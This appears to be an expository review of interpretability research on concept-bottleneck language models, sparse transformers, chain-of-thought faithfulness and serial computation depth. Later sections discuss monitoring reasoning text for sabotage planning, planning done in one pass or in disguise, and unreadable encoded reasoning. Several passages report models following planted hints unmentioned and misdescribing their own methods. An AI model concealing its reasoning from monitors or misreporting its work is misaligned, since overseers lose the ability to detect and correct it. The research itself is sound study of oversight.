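To measure how much the concept module's constraint worsens performance, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For every combination, they set four computing budgets, tried four to six model sizes at each budget, and fitted a curve to the lowest error reached at each budget. If the constraint did more harm at larger scale, the models with the module should fall further behind as the budgets grew.

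The interpretable models' error fell slightly faster than that of the unconstrained models, probably because the fixed library hinders the smallest ones most. The module makes up 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, and about 4% in Steerling-8B. The team concludes that interpretability carries a small, fixed penalty.

The experiments support this over a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The largest budget the paper lists for models with the module is about 30 times the smallest, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times that largest budget. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

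The team also tracked four measures of interpretability, and all of them improved with more computing:

- how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts
- how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap
- how much of each score comes from concepts and not the residual
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its name

Larger models did better mainly on the first two, while more training text mainly helped the last. Later training may not preserve these gains. When the team tuned Steerling-8B to follow instructions, its overlap measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86, although the other measures held steady or improved.

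Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times more training compute. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for the six peers. It beats two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but the best, OLMo 2 7B, averages 67.3%. The gap is wider among the versions tuned to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and five peers average 45.4%. These comparisons don't show how much the module itself lowers scores, because the models also differ in their data and training. The controlled comparison was done only on the smaller models.

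### How much passes through unnamed channels

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs makes a stronger claim than the equation for h supports when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original state, even if the concept vectors are random. The sum is informative only if training has moved most of the prediction into the concepts.

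The team reports that concepts contribute 87.6% of the score for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, but these figures count named and unnamed concepts together. Suppose the named concepts contribute 0.5 to the score for "drug", the unnamed ones 3.0 and the residual 0.5. The measure would then be 3.5 / 4.0, or 87.5%, although the named concepts contributed only an eighth of the total.

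The residual may matter fairly little in the finished model. Guide Labs removed it from Steerling-8B and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 36% for one trained with it. The team kept the residual for that reason.

People can still interpret some unnamed concepts. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs identifies one for British spelling, another for typing errors, and one for the word "you" across six languages. But someone had to interpret these after training, which is the kind of post-hoc explanation that the design was supposed to replace. The task is easier here because the model certainly computes with the variable being named, but the name can still be wrong.

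### Whether the names fit

A concept's name can also be inaccurate. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of a "sports" activation that also carries information about gender, a problem researchers call leakage. The activation's calculated contribution would still be exactly right, but a reader who relied on the name would miss part of what influenced the prediction.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concepts in earlier bottleneck models back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts by hand can increase a model's errors, because the correction removes extra information that the original activations carried.

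The Steerling-8B team first checked the concept library by showing nine annotators only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators rated the words as a recognisable idea in 55% of responses, as a borderline one in 27%, and as noise in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts below 3.

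That is decent evidence that the library's names describe the texts behind them, but it doesn't show whether the trained model uses each concept in the sense of its name. To check this, the team had a language model compare each name with the words that the concept most promotes. The average score was about 3.8 out of 5, where 4 means a match with minor noise. The training labels were also imperfect, as the model that assigned them averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance on new text.

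A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the further objection that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the labelled concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a way to check for this by correcting or corrupting the concepts. The model's answers should change less if it bypasses its bottleneck.

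In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this sort on Steerling-8B. They asked the model to identify patients who needed urgent care. Of 132 physician-written emergency cases, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, they then edited the 20 concepts most associated with that type of emergency. Surprisingly, the most effective edit was to switch those concepts off, which corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 correct answers wrong. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference between the two edits was not statistically significant.

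Editing the concepts clearly changed the answers, but knowing which concepts went with an emergency gave the researchers no better control than chance. The result comes from a single task, which the model did poorly even before the edits. The February release was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so the result may apply less to the later version.

### Making the network itself sparse

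A concept module does not make the transformer below it any easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the transformer itself interpretable, without choosing concepts in advance. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a person could hope to trace them.

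The researchers found the circuit for a task by removing as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to any opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

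The researchers also used their understanding of another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did then close nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the sparse model had not learned a peculiar method.

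Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing than an ordinary one of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their internal states at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark.

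Finding a small circuit for a chosen task doesn't show that the rest of the network is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined weights without choosing a task. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for those places, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues, and for about 10% in a later design by Drori that combines a sparse core with an ordinary output layer, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps a great deal, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

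### From a readable word to a readable argument

Both approaches explain how a model chooses its next word or fills a gap, but an argument depends on how one statement supports another. Suppose Steerling-8B writes that the perimeter of the 5-12-13 triangle is 30. The ranked concepts for "30" might include geometry and arithmetic, and they might well be the same if the model had wrongly taken the third side to be 17 and written "34". The computation that separates the right answer from the wrong one happens largely in the layers before the concept module, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

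Longer outputs make this worse. With up to 160 concepts for each token, a derivation of 1,000 tokens could come with 160,000 contributions. Most of the named concepts would be topics, and a reader can't tell from a list of topics whether one line of the derivation follows from the line before it.

The attribution to input tokens is more promising here. Applied to the model's own earlier text, it could indicate whether the written "13" affected the later "30". However, the team demonstrates it on prompts. Steerling-8B is also not yet well suited to studying long reasoning, because its base version scores 8% on a benchmark of harder mathematics problems and its training stops before the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

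Madsen, Ismail and colleagues list chains of thought among the post-hoc explanations they distrust. Their concept module breaks down the score of every word in a chain of thought, but the model could still reach its answer without using the written steps.

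## The view that a chain of thought is a rationalisation

A model rationalises when it writes reasoning to support an answer it has already settled on for other reasons. Barez and colleagues think chains of thought often work this way, and conclude that they are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". It is easy to accept that they aren't necessary, since researchers can study a network's internals without any written reasoning. Most of the paper is about why they aren't sufficient. Some of the evidence is experimental, including tests in which models follow a planted hint without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues also argue that the way a transformer computes may limit how faithful any written narrative can be.

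### Many paths and one narrative

A transformer's components work in parallel within a single forward pass. A model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division at the same time. Each can push the output towards 8, but a sentence of reasoning normally describes only one. Barez and colleagues infer that a chain of thought reports at most one of several causes and omits others that may have mattered, so it fails their requirement of completeness.

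The paths can also duplicate one another. If a model can recall that the square root of 144 is 12, deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its working makes no difference to the answer, even though the line is correct. When researchers block one route through a network, another can take over, which they call the Hydra effect.

This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The text is at fault when it omits a path that makes a real difference to the answer, as the order of the options did in the throw-in example. Parallel computation alone doesn't make it faulty, since Barez and colleagues don't ask for a piece-by-piece match. The parallel work also happens within each pass, while the passes themselves run in sequence, so a long derivation could correctly report which result came from which without saying how the network computed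 each one. Redundancy is also most likely on easy questions, because a problem that needs many passes leaves less room for a second route.

Barez and colleagues concede that much of the direct evidence for parallel paths comes from small models such as Llama 2 7B and may not carry over to larger ones. They also accept that the chain of thought may be part of the computation on hard tasks, and they recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

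### Adding 36 and 59

One example comes from work that traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The trace showed two paths. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

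When then asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed that the model had used a different one. The model had learned to add and had separately learned how people describe adding, and nothing in its training forced its description to match its method.

The model gave its one-word answer before anyone asked for its method, so its account of that method is an ordinary post-hoc explanation, although Barez and colleagues present the example as evidence about chains of thought.

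Suppose the model had instead written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and then answered 95. It might still not have used the working, since it can add these numbers without help. Or it might have copied the 9 and the 5 from the working, in which case the text would accurately show where those digits came from. The text still wouldn't explain how the network got 15 from 6 and 9, but a person who knows that sum by heart couldn't explain it either. The original example is therefore good evidence that models lack insight into their individual steps, but much weaker evidence that the steps of a long derivation don't matter.

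### The comparison with people

Barez and colleagues point out that people also give wrong accounts of their own behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions. A shopper may list sensible reasons for choosing a product when something in the surroundings influenced the choice. In studies of split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can't communicate normally, the hemisphere that controls language made up reasons for actions that the other hemisphere had started, although it had no access to the real cause.

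The paper calls the analogy speculative and doesn't claim that language models think like people. The analogy fits the 36 + 59 case well, because the model was also explaining something it had already done, but it fits reasoning before an answer less well. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper also writes words and figures that another person could read, but they need the figures to get the result.

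### How many researchers treat the text as an explanation

To find out how common the assumption is, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts and ran to at least eight pages, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the most relevant passages of each paper and classify it. It classified 244 of them as using chain of thought in a model or data set and presenting it as making the system interpretable. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous driving (17 of 27). In law it was one of four papers, too few to draw a conclusion. The proportion did not clearly fall over the period.

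The instructions to GPT-4o began by stating that chain of thought is not interpretable and that some papers "still" say it is, which could have biased it towards finding such papers. When the researchers classified the latest 100 papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83, and they put the false-positive rate at 5%. "About a quarter" is probably a fair estimate. But it measures what researchers write about their systems and doesn't show that doctors or engineers act on the reasoning.

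Barez and colleagues worry about what happens if people trust a chain of thought as an explanation. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a fixed sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues consider chains of thought useful for communication and don't ask developers to give them up, but they want separate checks before anyone relies on them as explanations.

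### Explaining before the answer or after it

If writing reasoning before the answer made it more trustworthy, readers should learn more from it than from a justification written afterwards. Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), using a measure called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is true.

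The researchers generated several altered questions for each explanation and dropped those for which the explanation gave no basis for predicting the model's answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the prediction matched the model's actual answer. In one failure, GPT-4 wrote that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

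The table gives the precision for two models and two tasks. People made the predictions for the yes/no questions, and GPT-4 made them for the task of choosing the better of two replies.

| Task | Model | Explanation before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Yes/no questions | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the better reply | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
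| Choosing the better reply | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to do better, but found no clear difference. The test could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Training models to write explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make the explanations more informative.

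So for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, putting the reasoning before the answer did not by itself give readers a reason to trust it more. But the test doesn't show that the reasoning was a rationalisation. GPT-4 may have used the sentence about pork to reach its answer about the BLT, then reasoned differently when asked about pork belly. A chain of thought can produce one answer and still be a poor predictor of the next, because the model writes a new chain of thought each time.

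Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the model's behaviour without an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) added that comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Explanations helped both people and AI judges. Reasoning written first raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 14.9, while explanations written afterwards raised them by 31.5 and 15.6, so order again made little difference.

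Results for newer models are less encouraging, at least for explanations after the fact. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked two Qwen models to explain their own mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. The explanations didn't improve the predictions of any of five AI judges. Explanations from versions with extra training helped the weak judges but misled the strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same kind of test to chains of thought and uses it as a training target. Its instructions tell the judge not to assume the model will answer correctly, since a capable judge could otherwise ignore the explanation and solve the question itself.

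### Dots in place of reasoning

A separate claim is that the chain of thought helps the model for reasons other than its meaning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) takes this position. It objects to calling the text "thoughts" and to assuming that correct steps and correct answers occur together, and it argues that attempts to make the tokens interpretable have mostly made them look like English.

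The simplest way to test the claim is to replace the reasoning with tokens without content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small model (34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of two-digit entries, the model must decide whether any three of them can be added so that the sum of each column ends in zero. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries work, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On harder versions, the model did badly when it had to answer immediately, but it reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots separated the list from the answer.

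The dots contain no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. The network can add the first and second entries at one dot, the first and third at another, and so on, because no sum depends on any other. The next layer checks each sum for a third entry that completes it, and the final position collects the results.

Pfau and colleagues also found that the model learned to use dots only when its training included worked solutions that split the puzzle into those same independent sums. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Even in theory, dots can't replace a written chain of thought on problems that need a long series of dependent steps, because when every token is a dot, the network can't write down a result for a later pass to use. Two commercial models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better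 with filler tokens on ordinary benchmarks.

More recent models do benefit from filler tokens, without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt had models answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, or 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Meaningless Latin worked equally well, and counting to 3,000 worked no better. With written reasoning, the model solved 90.6%. Filler therefore raised the score about an eighth as much as written reasoning did, and Greenblatt cautions that it may help only with arithmetic.

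In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked at what the network does during the filler. They gave the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" DeepSeek V3's internal state encoded the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, it had usually retrieved both numbers but failed to add them. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

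They also checked that the answer depended on these states. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the internal state at the dots from one question into the other. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the question the state was copied from 13% of the time. This is clear evidence that a current type of model can do relevant computation while processing text that is uninformative to a reader. A model could also do computation that it doesn't write down while producing an ordinary chain of thought.

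### Reasoning taken from the wrong problem

A group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University has tested reasoning that, unlike dots, looks meaningful, but that belongs to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving the path, the model had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores whichever cell looks most promising. Each line of this trace records a cell that the algorithm has found or finished with, so a program can replay the trace and detect any illegal step.

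The researchers trained one model on mazes with correct traces and another on the same mazes with the traces swapped, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search trace of an unrelated maze. They trained a third model on the paths alone. On new mazes of the same type, the model without traces solved 10.0%, the one with correct traces 79.9% and the one with swapped traces 83.3%. The model trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. Models trained and tested on a second, cave-like type of maze solved 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones.

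A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model is solving, so its benefit must come from something else, possibly the extra positions for computing, as with the dots. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. As they swapped a larger proportion of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion approached 100%.

They also found that training on correct traces doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. On the longest mazes they tried, only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path made this worse in one case. The cave-trained model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is relevant to reasoning models because their developers often reward them in a similar way.

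Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, obtained a similar result with word problems. They used artificial problems, such as counting the organs in a salt marsh's manatees, for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step needs. A small model trained only on valid reasoning solved nearly all problems of familiar length. On the longest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In more than half of those cases, the reasoning had correct arithmetic and form and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, an error that a reader skimming the text would probably have missed.

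### What odd tokens show about ordinary reasoning

These experiments show that written tokens can help a model without meaning what they appear to mean, but not that the tokens in ordinary reasoning work that way. The maze models were trained only on text about mazes, and the swapped model was trained to write searches unrelated to the problem. A general language model learns from a huge amount of writing in which one statement usually bears on the next. When Bao and colleagues corrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo's working on school word problems, its accuracy fell sharply, which would be strange if the words were only filler.

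The evidence now extends beyond toy models to DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on their mazes. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning language models on reasoning written by other models, even when it ended in a wrong answer, could improve them more than fine-tuning on correct reasoning written by people. The paper's explanation is that the model-written text was closer to what the models being trained would have produced themselves. But reasoning with a wrong final answer may still contain many good steps, so this is a much milder corruption than swapping.

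Other evidence suggests that content does matter in ordinary reasoning. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared verbose and concise versions of the same reasoning across 25 models and found almost no difference for most reasoning models. If extra tokens were what helped, the longer versions should have worked better. Where length did help, the gain came from passages that checked the work. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning on the same equations. During filler, the internal states looked like the model's usual single-pass calculation spread over more positions. During written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it down, so the written steps tracked the computation.

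Puduppully and colleagues call their conclusion "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter, and their results with swapped reasoning show why. A model trained on reasoning from unrelated problems solved 82% of problems of the lengths it had trained on, but most of those were short. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than those in its training, it scored 16–17%, about the same as always answering zero, while a model trained on valid reasoning solved 58% of the hardest problems. A model trained on lightly scrambled reasoning, which never passed the checker but kept most of its content, did as well as the one trained on valid reasoning, even on these longer problems.

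## The view that a chain of thought is working memory the model relies on

Puduppully and colleagues trained models on reasoning from unrelated problems. These models solved short problems but failed on long ones, as one would expect if language models use the chain of thought to store intermediate results when a problem is too long for a single pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls the chain of thought a form of working memory.

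### Why results have to leave the network

Inside a transformer, results move up through the layers and forward to later positions. If the network computes an intermediate result at layer 20, layers 21 and above can use it, at the same position or (through attention) at later ones, but layers 1 to 20 cannot. Each step that depends on the previous one therefore uses up more layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through a written token, which enters the next pass at layer 1. So a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text.

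Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long a computation a network can do between one readable token and the next. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers counts as three, because the network can do four additions at once, then two, then one. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the count is at most 11,662. Only 340 of those come from the length of the input, even at the longest input the model accepts.

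The network performs many billions of operations for each token, so nearly all its work happens in parallel. But each operation is a single addition or multiplication, and nobody knows how many make up one step of reasoning. The number of operations per token is more useful for comparing models than for predicting which problems a model can solve without writing out a chain of thought.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a similar measure. Among models with public weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Widening the layers adds little, because depth grows only with the logarithm of width. Developers have instead lengthened serial computations by having models write more. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is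 within a factor of two of GPT-4's, though architectures that loop their layers could go much deeper.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory makes the argument exact by considering a transformer with a fixed number of layers and asking what happens as its input grows without limit. The theorems use three classes of problem, where n is the length of the input:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. Gates can take any number of inputs, and some of them output the majority value.
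- **NC¹** lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
- **P** contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

The table combines results from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

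| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including problems that are probably outside TC⁰ |
| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The surprising result in the second row has a simple explanation. If each token has two possible values, 20 tokens can form only about a million different texts. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written, so a text this short doesn't let the model do anything a shallow circuit couldn't.

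For longer texts, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate, which the network computes by using attention to look up the values of the gate's inputs and then combining them. Each token then re-enters at the first layer, so a deeper circuit doesn't require more layers.

These results depend on several assumptions. The limits on models that write nothing assume that the network calculates with limited precision, and they matter only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe. The positive results use weights that the researchers construct by hand. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that training may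 not find suitable weights even when they exist.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, removed the need for an unproven conjecture. In their task, the model applies L functions in sequence, each to the previous result. They proved that the size of a transformer with L layers must grow as some power of the input length to do this, whereas a single-layer transformer that writes out its steps can be far smaller.

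However, the bound is too weak to limit any model in use. It excludes a network only if the product of its number of attention heads, the size of each head and the bits per number is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, and the product for any real network is thousands of times larger. The theorem proves only that writing can help in principle.

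### A long list of shuffles

The standard example of a serial problem is a list of shuffles of five objects. The instruction "2 3 1 4 5" means that the object in place 2 moves to place 1, the object in place 3 moves to place 2, the object in place 1 moves to place 3, and the last two stay where they are. A model that writes out its work records the arrangement after every shuffle:

| Shuffle | Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
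|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 2 | 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 3 | 5 2 3 4 1 | A C D E B |
| 4 | 2 1 3 5 4 | C A D B E |

Each line requires only the previous line and one instruction, so the work per line stays the same whether the list has four shuffles or 4,000.

A model that must answer in one pass can apply only a limited number of shuffles one after another, but it can also combine them in pairs. Shuffles 1 and 2 combine into 2 3 4 5 1, and shuffles 3 and 4 combine into 2 5 3 1 4. Combining those two results gives 3 1 4 2 5, which turns A B C D E into C A D B E, as before. The network can work on both pairs at once, so it needs two rounds instead of four. A thousand shuffles need ten rounds, and a million need twenty.

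The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so a network of fixed depth eventually runs out of layers. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no cleverer method would let such a network handle lists of every length. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this is true.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the task. Networks that wrote out the steps could solve it, while those that didn't mostly got about 20% of the places right, no better than guessing among five objects. The researchers also trained networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without writing them down and reading them back. Those networks didn't solve the task well either, so the benefit of writing out the steps didn't come only from the extra training signal.

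### How far one pass can get

The pairing method also shows that the limit can be a long way off. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n shuffles, where the brackets mean rounding up. By that formula, 32 layers can handle 64 shuffles and 80 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 70B, can handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.)

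They then trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on a version of the task and measured the longest list each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. According to the curve they fitted, the limit is about 23 shuffles with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. Adding width helped much less. Making a 6-layer network eight times wider raised its limit from about 9 shuffles to about 30.

Trained networks do seem to find the pairing method. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined language models they had trained or fine-tuned to compose permutations. Some used a procedure very like combining in pairs. Others first computed whether the overall permutation was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements, and then used a similar procedure to choose among the rest.

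So an 80-layer network with the right weights could solve the textbook example of a problem that needs written steps, and do so in a single pass at any length a user is likely to type. That makes the example weaker evidence about real models, but there are two replies.

Ordinary models track state far less well than they could in theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on tracking problems in six formats and took each model's best result. Even these results were below the theoretical limit, and worse than those of networks trained directly on the task.

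The other reply is that some problems probably don't have a shortcut like pairing, which works for shuffles because two shuffles combine into one that is no harder to apply than either. Suppose instead that the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, and repeat this n times. For suitable moduli, cryptographers assume that nobody can finish in much fewer than n successive steps, however many processors they use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a standard form of planning under uncertainty as another problem that shallow circuits probably can't solve. If real planning resembles these problems more than it resembles shuffling, there is a stronger case that models need written steps, but the theorems don't show which it resembles.

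### Text can store a result without being readable

If a model solves a problem that is too long for one pass, something in its text must have carried the intermediate results, but the theorems don't require that a person be able to read them. The proofs would also hold for a model that assigned an ordinary word to each of the 120 arrangements of five objects, writing "however" for B C D E A and "garden" for A C D E B.

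The chain of thought in the proof by Li and colleagues is already a text of this kind. It is a string of gate values, and the network's encoding of positions records which gate each value belongs to. Someone who saw only the text could not tell what was being calculated.

Korbak and colleagues claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand it "by default". The transformer architecture supports the first claim, but the second depends on training. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, learning to predict human writing pushes a network to use words in their usual senses, because that is how people use them in the text it must predict. Reinforcement learning adds pressure to write whatever leads to correct answers, and with enough of it the model's words may drift from their usual senses.

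Sheffield and colleagues deliberately separate the depth of a model's hidden computation from the readability of its chain of thought. Their measure counts text as a break in the hidden computation even if training has made the text garbled, because they want developers to be able to calculate a model's depth before training it. A model can therefore have low hidden depth and a chain of thought that nobody can follow.

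### Needing to write and tending to write

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't otherwise do the task, or simply because it has learned to write that way. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. A model needs its text to track squarings through thousands of steps, but one that writes "24 is three eights, so the answer is 8" could have answered at once. The second text may be just as clear as the first, so a reader can't tell from the style whether the model needed to write it.

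The difference matters most when something is missing from the text. An engineer might search a transcript for signs that a model planned to sabotage a piece of software and find none. If the sabotage would have required long planning, their absence is some evidence against it, because the model would have had to do that planning in the text, though possibly in disguise. The evidence is weak if the model could have worked out the sabotage in one pass. Searching is still worthwhile, since models often write down things they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues think this tendency can expose misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they don't consider it robust.

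Which tasks need writing depends on the model, and the set shrinks as models become able to do more without it.

### Treating the text as a scratchpad

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) thinking of the chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. It recommends that researchers study how models use the scratchpad, especially where the behaviour of interest requires it, and ask whether the text is informative enough to reveal that behaviour.

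METR uses an invented example in which a prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the problem, then writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The story about the dream is false, but the text is still very useful as a scratchpad, because readers can see the calculation and notice that it has nothing to do with the problem.

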